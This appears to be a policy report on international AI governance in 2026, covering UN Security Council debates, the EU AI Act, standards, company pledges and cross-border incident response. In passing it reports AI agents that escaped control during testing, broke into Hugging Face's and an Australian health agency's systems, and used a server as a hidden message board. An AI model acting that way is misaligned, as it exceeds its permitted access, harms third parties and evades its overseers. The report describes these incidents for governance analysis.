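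The Security Council has so far only discussed AI. It held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and an open debate in September 2025. In December 2025, four of its members issued a joint statement urging states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement allowed for more discussion without forcing early decisions on disputed questions.

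On 23 September 2026 France, which held the monthly presidency of the UN Security Council, convened its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France justified bringing the subject to the Council on the grounds that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that such threats fall within the Council's responsibilities. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

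Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing was the most demanding of these requests because it requires an authority that can refuse a licence.

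It also makes the Panel's position more delicate. Bengio is free to hold any opinion as a scientist, but the press introduced him as co-chair of a body that is not allowed to recommend policy. A government that dislikes licensing could now argue that the Panel's co-chair has taken a side. A rule that silenced scientists for three years would be worse, though, because it would drive many good ones away.

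Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they can give strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

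Altman's first condition would be strict if states took it literally. METR found a month later that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents in July. The condition's effect depends largely on who decides when the evidence is strong enough, and it would add little to what developers already do if they make that decision themselves.

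Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises. Finally, he asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security.

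The proposed ban is the easiest of these to agree on, partly because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states from developing biological weapons by any means, though it has no inspectorate. A new text would add something only if it required developers to act, for example by testing models for dangerous biological capabilities before release. That would revive the disputes over testing and verification that a narrow agreement was meant to avoid.

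Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July attack, suggested that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents did. He warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also objected to science-fiction imagery and wanted wider use of open-source tools. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its experience in July supports the request for records, since it had to announce the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

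Three of the four speakers run companies that any new rules would affect. Common standards would probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic less than they would cost a smaller rival. A company that asks for regulation in New York can also still oppose a bill in Washington. Yet all four speakers, including the two whose companies would have the most to report, wanted better reporting or disclosure of incidents.

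### Five permanent members, five positions

The speakers had asked for more than the Council's permanent members could agree on.

| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism |
| United Kingdom | The world needs a single set of standards, and the G20 should work on it in 2027 |
| United States | Countries should share in AI's benefits without a new global governance structure |
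| China | The UN should be the main channel for a framework with broad support |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and only governments should negotiate |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. He said that worries about control are no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

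Other American officials had given the reasons earlier. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports a June speech at a meeting of the Pax Silica supply-chain group, in which Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued that governments should see AI as an opportunity before they think of restricting it. He also argued that countries should join partnerships of free-market economies instead of trying to build every part of the technology themselves. The day before the Council met, President Trump said the United States would reject attempts to control the technology as it tried to win the race with China.

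The worry that the Dialogue will drift into rule-making has some basis, but the United States risks less from talking than Kratsios's warning suggests. States set up the Dialogue to exchange views, and its next co-chairs already have to look for common understandings that will feed into a review of a UN agreement. Diplomats often build rules this way, through a series of modest texts. But common understandings aren't binding, and the United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

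An offer to share the benefits also does not help a country that has suffered harm. Australia's close alliance with the United States and access to American models did not protect its health database from an American company's agent. The United States also seems to want some international rules. Shortly before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The United States objects mainly to universal institutions, in which it would have one vote among 193.

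China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended those institutions. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He urged states to coordinate their rules and technical standards and soon agree on a framework with broad support. He also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, action against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, and human control over final decisions when AI is used militarily.

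Much of the speech was about access. Fu said that states have the right to choose their own AI products, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. The description fits Pax Silica and the American chip controls, though he named no country. He also encouraged open-source AI, in which Chinese companies are strong, and invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had helped set up in Shanghai.

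These proposals suit China, and developing countries have their own good reasons to like them. Their weakness for AI security is that they are vague. According to Xinhua's report, the speech did not offer to let outsiders test Chinese frontier models or count chips in Chinese data centres. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to oversight within the UN, which is probably accurate. A framework that needs broad support will take years to negotiate, and China can help decide how much oversight it contains.

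Russia's position would also limit what the UN could do. According to Xinhua's account of the debate, Russia's deputy ambassador said that humans must stay in control of AI but that each state should decide how. Russia also wants talks to be between governments and based on consensus. Strictly limiting talks to governments would exclude the companies that know most about what frontier models can do.

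France and Britain were the only permanent members that asked for common rules for developers. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Britain plans to pursue a single set of standards through the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. It may have chosen the G20 because the group includes the United States and China but gives neither a formal veto, although in practice it works by consensus.

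The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on conflict and rapid technological change. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu told the Council that AI could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, had said in September that the UN was not leading but had not yet been excluded.

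### Weapons, cyberspace and technical standards

The UN took its most definite step of 2026 on 21 November, when governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

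It took 13 years of discussion to get that far, and the weapons developed in the meantime. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that in August a Russian drone had apparently used AI to choose its own target and had killed three Ukrainians. Guterres had wanted a ban on weapons without human control by 2026. The experts are due to deliver a draft in late 2028, which states would still have to adopt.

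Any rules the talks produce will cover little of what developers and testers mean by AI security. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to an agent that breaks into a company's systems during a test, because nobody built it as a weapon. But the talks may produce a legal definition of "human control" that negotiators on other subjects could use.

The UN's permanent forum on cyberspace is the natural place to discuss what a state owes other states when an AI agent on its territory accidentally attacks them. The UN's eleven voluntary norms do not cover that case, and governments are unlikely to quickly add one that does.

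The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva, does the most technical work. It coordinates radio frequencies, publishes technical standards and brings people together. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) describes a meeting that the ITU organised with 53 other UN bodies, attended by participants from around 170 countries. The two chairs drew up ten "pillars" for governing AI, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offered as material for the Global Dialogue.

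The ITU's standards may matter more than its meetings. One of them, X.509, sets the format of the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A similar standard for AI agents could let a server check which company runs a program that connects to it. The operators of well-behaved agents would then be easy to reach when something went wrong. The standard wouldn't stop an agent that had escaped from a test and was using a stolen password, but such an agent would be easier to notice if legitimate agents identified themselves.

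### What universal membership gains and costs

Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the UN's legitimacy and its greatest difficulty both come from including every country on formally equal terms. A text that comes out of the process carries weight everywhere, but it is hard to get so many governments to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab stress the benefit of including every country. They see the Dialogue as a rare exception at a time when other opportunities for countries and civil society groups to work together are shrinking fast.

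When every member has to agree, a larger membership makes agreement less likely. If each government were independently 99% likely to accept a proposal, ten governments would all accept it about 90% of the time, and 193 would all accept it about 14% of the time. The true odds are better because real governments bargain, copy their allies and change drafts to win over the last objectors, but these changes usually weaken the text.

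The General Assembly avoids this problem because it can vote, as it did on the Panel's members, but its decisions are recommendations. If 191 states supported a resolution and the United States and China ignored it, the resolution would leave out the countries with 90% of the leading AI computing power.

How much that matters depends on the subject. A limit on large training runs concerns a handful of developers in two or three countries, and an agreement between their governments would achieve almost all of its effect. Including the other members from the start would slow the talks and add little, though they would have good reason to complain if the result favoured the countries that wrote it.

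Open-weight models and flaws in widely used software, by contrast, concern every country. If a state is missing from a warning system, attackers can keep using its unpatched servers against other states. The governments of countries with frontier AI developers therefore cannot solve these problems without the 118 countries that had no part in the main discussions.

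## Which laws, standards and organisations exist outside the United Nations?

Outside the United Nations, the European Union is the only international body that can legally demand access to a frontier model, fine its developer and order the model off the market. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI can bind states that ratify it, but lets them exclude national security. Technical standards, company pledges and summit declarations are not binding unless a law or contract makes them so. The new groupings led by China and the United States deal mostly with access and supply chains.

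### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, calls it the first legal framework for AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give businesses that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of these requirements.

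Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means that they are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk. At the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips would perform that many operations in 29 days. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

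A compute threshold is simple to apply, but it can miss capable models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Engineers usually estimate six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold, and can still designate a model below it on other evidence, such as test results or number of users. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should be an exception.

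For a model with systemic risk, the developer must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

The law doesn't specify how many tests are enough or which kinds of thieves the defences must stop. A *code of practice*, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, fills in some of these details. Signatories to its chapter on safety and security decide in advance which risks they will not accept. They test their models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for loss of control and for harmful manipulation. They normally have to involve outside evaluators.

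To prevent theft of model weights, the code's signatories must plan for insiders and for outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The code largely lets developers decide whether to plan for state hackers too, so a company could follow it and still lose its weights to a determined intelligence agency.

The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

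Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law, while other developers have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### How the Act reaches foreign developers

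The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou as well as Mistral in Paris. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the AI Office can contact.

Some of the benefit of EU rules reaches people outside Europe. A developer normally has one set of model weights for the whole world, so guarding them better to comply with EU rules benefits people everywhere. So does an evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability. But a company can run stricter filters for European users and weaker ones elsewhere.

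The law also applies mainly to models on the European market, so a company can avoid most of the duties by keeping a model out of Europe. But an agent under test in California can reach a server in Helsinki even if nobody in Finland can buy the model. If the Commission ordered a recall, only European customers would lose the model.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models were still being tested. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when an agent escapes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle also begins at the start of its main training run, and developers should manage systemic risk from then on. That reading suits the problem better because some of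 the worst conduct of 2026 came from models in testing.

People who modify open-weight models mostly fall outside these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, and removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that.

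### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), gaining that power made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly "EU AI supervision enters the stage of real enforcement"). It has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model, and for whistleblowers.

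*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. For any company with a turnover under €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a small start-up.

The powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to be more active. The complaint is politically fair, but the code might not have changed much. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the intrusion, so even if the five-day deadline applied, the company still had most of that time left.

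On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents foreign developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative during the year without enforcement. In the new requests, the Office assumes that companies have already prepared their documents and appointed a representative.

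Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a journalist asked the European Commission about OpenAI's agents on 11 September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

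The Commission can credibly threaten to recall a model only if it can show that the model is dangerous. The unit that would do this had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute found it hard to run even one set of cyber tests safely, and the AI Office has to cover every developer of the most capable models on the European market. The Office can hire outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but it will probably depend for some time on tests that the developers run or pay for.

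*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resources of enforcement. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Such an agreement would still have a purpose alongside the European law, because that law's powers are limited to the EU market.

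The EU has postponed the Act's rules for *high-risk* uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, until December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it has postponed them until August 2028. These rules mostly concern safety and fair treatment, and the delay did not affect the duties for frontier models.

California, where several leading developers are based, has a narrower law. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their own models. The EU's market-based law handles the risks of internal use awkwardly. But SB 53 gives the state no power to test models, and the maximum penalty is $1 million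 per violation, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) calls it the first legally binding global treaty on AI. It is global in that states outside Europe may join. The United States, Israel, Britain and the EU signed on the first day.

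States that join the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must set up risk assessment and independent oversight, and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. States apply these rules to their own public bodies. For private companies, they can either apply the rules or take other suitable measures, which gives them a lot of discretion.

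The treaty's exemptions cover much of AI security. A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A government that treats more of its AI work as national security therefore has less of it covered. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research and development until someone makes the system available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

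The treaty might still help in some security cases. If police used a hacked or badly guarded AI system to decide whom to arrest, the victims could invoke the treaty's rules on risk and remedies. But it doesn't require states to test frontier models or protect their weights, and it sets up no inspection body. Instead, its members report to a conference and discuss one another's progress.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, too few signatories had done so. American ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and seems unlikely while the president opposes international control of AI.

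### What a security standard requires

ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies from around the world, has a baseline standard for the cybersecurity of AI, EN 304 223. It is based on a British government code and has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under these principles, developers and operators keep an inventory of their models and data, control access to them, check components from suppliers, and record what the system and its users do. They also prepare and test a plan for incidents.

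In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an auditor can fail a company for ignoring a requirement but not a recommendation. Even routine requirements are useful. For example, good records and a rehearsed plan might have helped the OpenAI staff who repaired their server in July notice that agents were using it as a message board.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish joint standards that national delegations vote on. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a *management system* that sets out who is responsible for AI in an organisation, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it corrects mistakes. An independent auditor can certify that a company follows the standard. The certificate covers how the company works and gives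 little information about what its models can do. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but the certificate did not resolve METR's later doubts about Anthropic's models.

NIST, the American standards institute, writes guidance that anyone may use for free. Its AI Risk Management Framework tells organisations to assign responsibility, identify risks in context, measure them and deal with them, but nobody certifies compliance.

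Under the AI Act, if a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted, regulators must presume that the company meets the legal duty the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, have a joint committee to write these standards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July discussion counted the approval of the committee's first standard among the year's successes. By then the law had been in force for almost two years. For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of standards until they are ready.

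Purchasing requirements can often set security standards faster than legislation. American federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls to their computer systems, and companies that sell them cloud services must meet it too. In 2025 NIST began to adapt those controls to AI. Once agencies adopt the adapted version, developers that want to sell to them will have to follow it, even without a new law from Congress. A large hospital group or bank can impose similar requirements through its contracts.

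Under trade law, members of the World Trade Organization should base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country whose rules for AI products differ greatly from those standards may have to justify the difference.

Standards work best for problems that engineers already know how to solve, such as controlling access to a server. They work less well for frontier evaluation, where a premature standard could entrench a bad method. The companies with the most experts to send to standards committees also have the most influence over the text. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues warned that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A server in Brazil might then need two ways to identify the agents that connect to it.

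### What companies promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI.

Each company promised to set limits beyond which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, explain how it would stay within them, and publish its plan before the next summit, in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks within those limits, and to protect unreleased model weights against theft, including by its own staff.

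In the spring of 2025, METR counted published plans from 12 of the 20 signatories. That is a respectable share for a promise with no penalty, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. A company can also change its plan, and competition may push it to do so, just as it makes governments wait for one another. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

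The promises were hard to enforce, even through public pressure. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The text set no deadline for publishing such documents, so nobody could settle the dispute.

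The commitments have mattered more as a draft for legislation. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both require the kind of plan that companies first promised voluntarily, so a developer covered by either can no longer drop its plan at will. The commitments are still voluntary for companies outside those laws, including most Chinese signatories if they keep their models off the European market. Z.AI and MiniMax, which joined the commitments after Seoul, are on the American list of companies accused of distillation. The commitments did not forbid distillation, so neither company broke them even if the accusation is true.

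### From Bletchley to Geneva

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. Leaders at Seoul agreed to link their countries' testing institutes, which led to the network founded later in 2024.

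The summits' names changed as their emphasis shifted. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris meeting in 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the Delhi meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. India organised the Delhi programme around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The broader agenda attracted countries that had little reason to attend a meeting about frontier models they could neither build nor inspect. But participants now divide their attention among security, jobs, energy and public services. The summits have no permanent staff or budget, so each host decides how much of the previous agenda to keep. Their most useful results are the projects that others continue between meetings, especially the testing network and the scientific review.

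### The G7 and the OECD

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, share information about incidents and protect the models' weights.

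Developers can report on how they follow the code by filling in a questionnaire published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round in April 2025. The answers let outsiders compare companies' methods, but nobody checks that the answers are true.

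The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026 to draw on more sources of data. A month later its leaders met at Évian in France, with the heads of several AI companies as guests, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues point out that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The texts covered sharing information about incidents and securing supply chains, and their most specific commitments on AI, such as adapting chatbots to a user's age, concerned children. A reporting scheme can survive without the leaders' attention, but companies will answer the questionnaire more carefully if they think important people read their answers.

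The OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019, are recommendations to governments, which face no sanction for ignoring them. In 2024, OECD members added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm.

The OECD's influence is clearer in its definitions, since the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. Similar definitions help companies that have to comply with several laws. They could also help states that want to exchange warnings, because those states first have to agree on what they are warning about. However, the OECD cannot provide agreement with China, which is not a member.

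### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses that the new body follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

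The first signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (National Business Daily, 2026). By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

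China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said three days later that China was the first country to ratify it. Xinhua reported that Guo still described the organisation as in preparation and said China would work to get it running. With one known ratification out of 38, WAICO consisted of a signed agreement and a planned headquarters, and its effectiveness was untested.

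The organisation's announced tasks are modest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Guo spoke of practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Nobody has announced that the organisation will have the power to test models, inspect data centres or investigate incidents. The agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, so the phrase alone doesn't show which dangers the members have in mind.

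Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw WAICO more as an exercise in optics than as a set of clear commitments, and thought that China had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. They also noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones. Most African states had not signed, but those that had made up about a third of the first signatories.

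WAICO could still become useful for security. Many of its members have no testing institute, and Chinese researchers could help them to evaluate models in their own languages or repair vulnerable servers. China is absent from the international network of institutes, so WAICO might give China and the network's members somewhere to compare methods. But support for open-source development works against security when a model has dangerous abilities. WAICO also depends on China for its seat and its main sponsor, so it will find it awkward to criticise a Chinese developer.

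### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare minerals among friendly countries. Its founding declaration is non-binding, and the State Department coordinates the work. Ten partners joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. They included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

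Its membership gives the group more practical influence than its legal status suggests. The chip industry depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. If their governments coordinate, they can affect who gets AI chips without signing a treaty. However, the binding restrictions are in each country's own export law.

The State Department is offering money for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed approved shipments through customs. It plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system's purpose is faster trade, but a reliable record of where chips go is also the first thing a verifier would need for an international chip register. The system would cover only members' shipments, and it would not show what anyone did with a chip after delivery.

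Pax Silica does little about the models themselves. Its members have no duty to test a model, guard its weights or report an incident. A related statement on AI, which the United States and 34 other countries signed in June, is about growth. Participants in the July discussion complained that the initiative had no public plan and too little money for its ambitions. Membership of the American-led group had not protected signatories when Washington forced Anthropic to switch off Fable, and many also wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

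The same participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps. Kazakhstan has so far avoided that choice by signing both, which it can do because neither group requires much of its members that would conflict with the other. Belonging to both would become harder if WAICO adopted technical standards that Pax Silica countries rejected, or if the United States made access to chips depend on leaving WAICO.

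### The institutions compared

| Body or instrument | Members or parties | Binding force | Security task | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; covers any developer on their market | Law, with fines and recalls | Evaluation, incident reports and protection of the most capable models | Yes: documents and access to models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | State law, with small fines | Published risk plans and incident reports | No power to test models |
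| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, from any continent | Treaty, once five have ratified | Risk assessment and remedies; exempts national security and defence | None |
| ISO/IEC standards | National standards bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Managing AI risks within an organisation | Auditors, at companies that seek a certificate |
| ETSI standards | Companies, public bodies and others | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Baseline cybersecurity for AI systems | None of its own |
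| NIST guidance | A US agency; anyone may use its work | Voluntary; some security controls bind federal agencies | Managing risks and securing systems | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Promise | Risk limits and protection of weights | None |
| AI summits | Vary with the host | None | Political attention; backed the testing network and the scientific review | None |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None | Joint tests and shared methods | None of its own |
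| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven states and the EU; companies report | Voluntary | Code of conduct and public questionnaires | None |
| OECD | 38 states | Recommendations | Shared principles and definitions | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members in November 2026 | Treaty, with the organisation still being set up | Technical standards and help for developing countries | None announced |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Secure supplies of chips and minerals | None |

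## Who is told, and who acts, when an AI incident crosses a border?

Usually the company whose model caused the incident decides whom to tell, and the victim does much of the work to stop it. No government has a general duty to warn another about an AI incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for such warnings, but by early December neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would count as an incident.

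### Six steps, and who can take them

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, at least twelve weeks later. A full response to such a case has six steps.

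| Step | Who can do it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer, if it monitors its agents; the victim's security staff; cloud companies | Anyone watching agents that people run privately on open-weight models |
| Classify | The developer, under its own rules or those of the EU and California | A scale of severity that countries share |
| Notify | The developer, the victim, national emergency teams | A duty on states to warn one another |
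| Contain | The developer can stop the agent; the victim can disconnect its system | A way for the victim's government to stop an agent abroad |
| Investigate | The developer, police, outside researchers with the developer's consent | A body that can demand records in both countries |
| Learn | Anyone who reads a published account | Anyone checking that other developers fix the same weakness |

People can detect an incident and still fail to classify it correctly. This happened before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI staff repaired a server without recognising what its message board meant.

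An intrusion by an AI agent is hardest for the victim to contain. An agent with a stolen password looks much like an ordinary user, so the operator of a foreign database may have to block every user to be sure of blocking the agent. If the developer knew about the intrusion, it could end it by stopping one process.

Air accident investigations are a possible model for shared investigations of AI incidents. Rules attached to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, and allow the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft to send representatives. Australian investigators of an AI intrusion have no such arrangement. They can read their own server's records, but the agent's instructions and written reasoning are in California, and a formal request for evidence through the courts can take months.

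### What Washington and Beijing agreed

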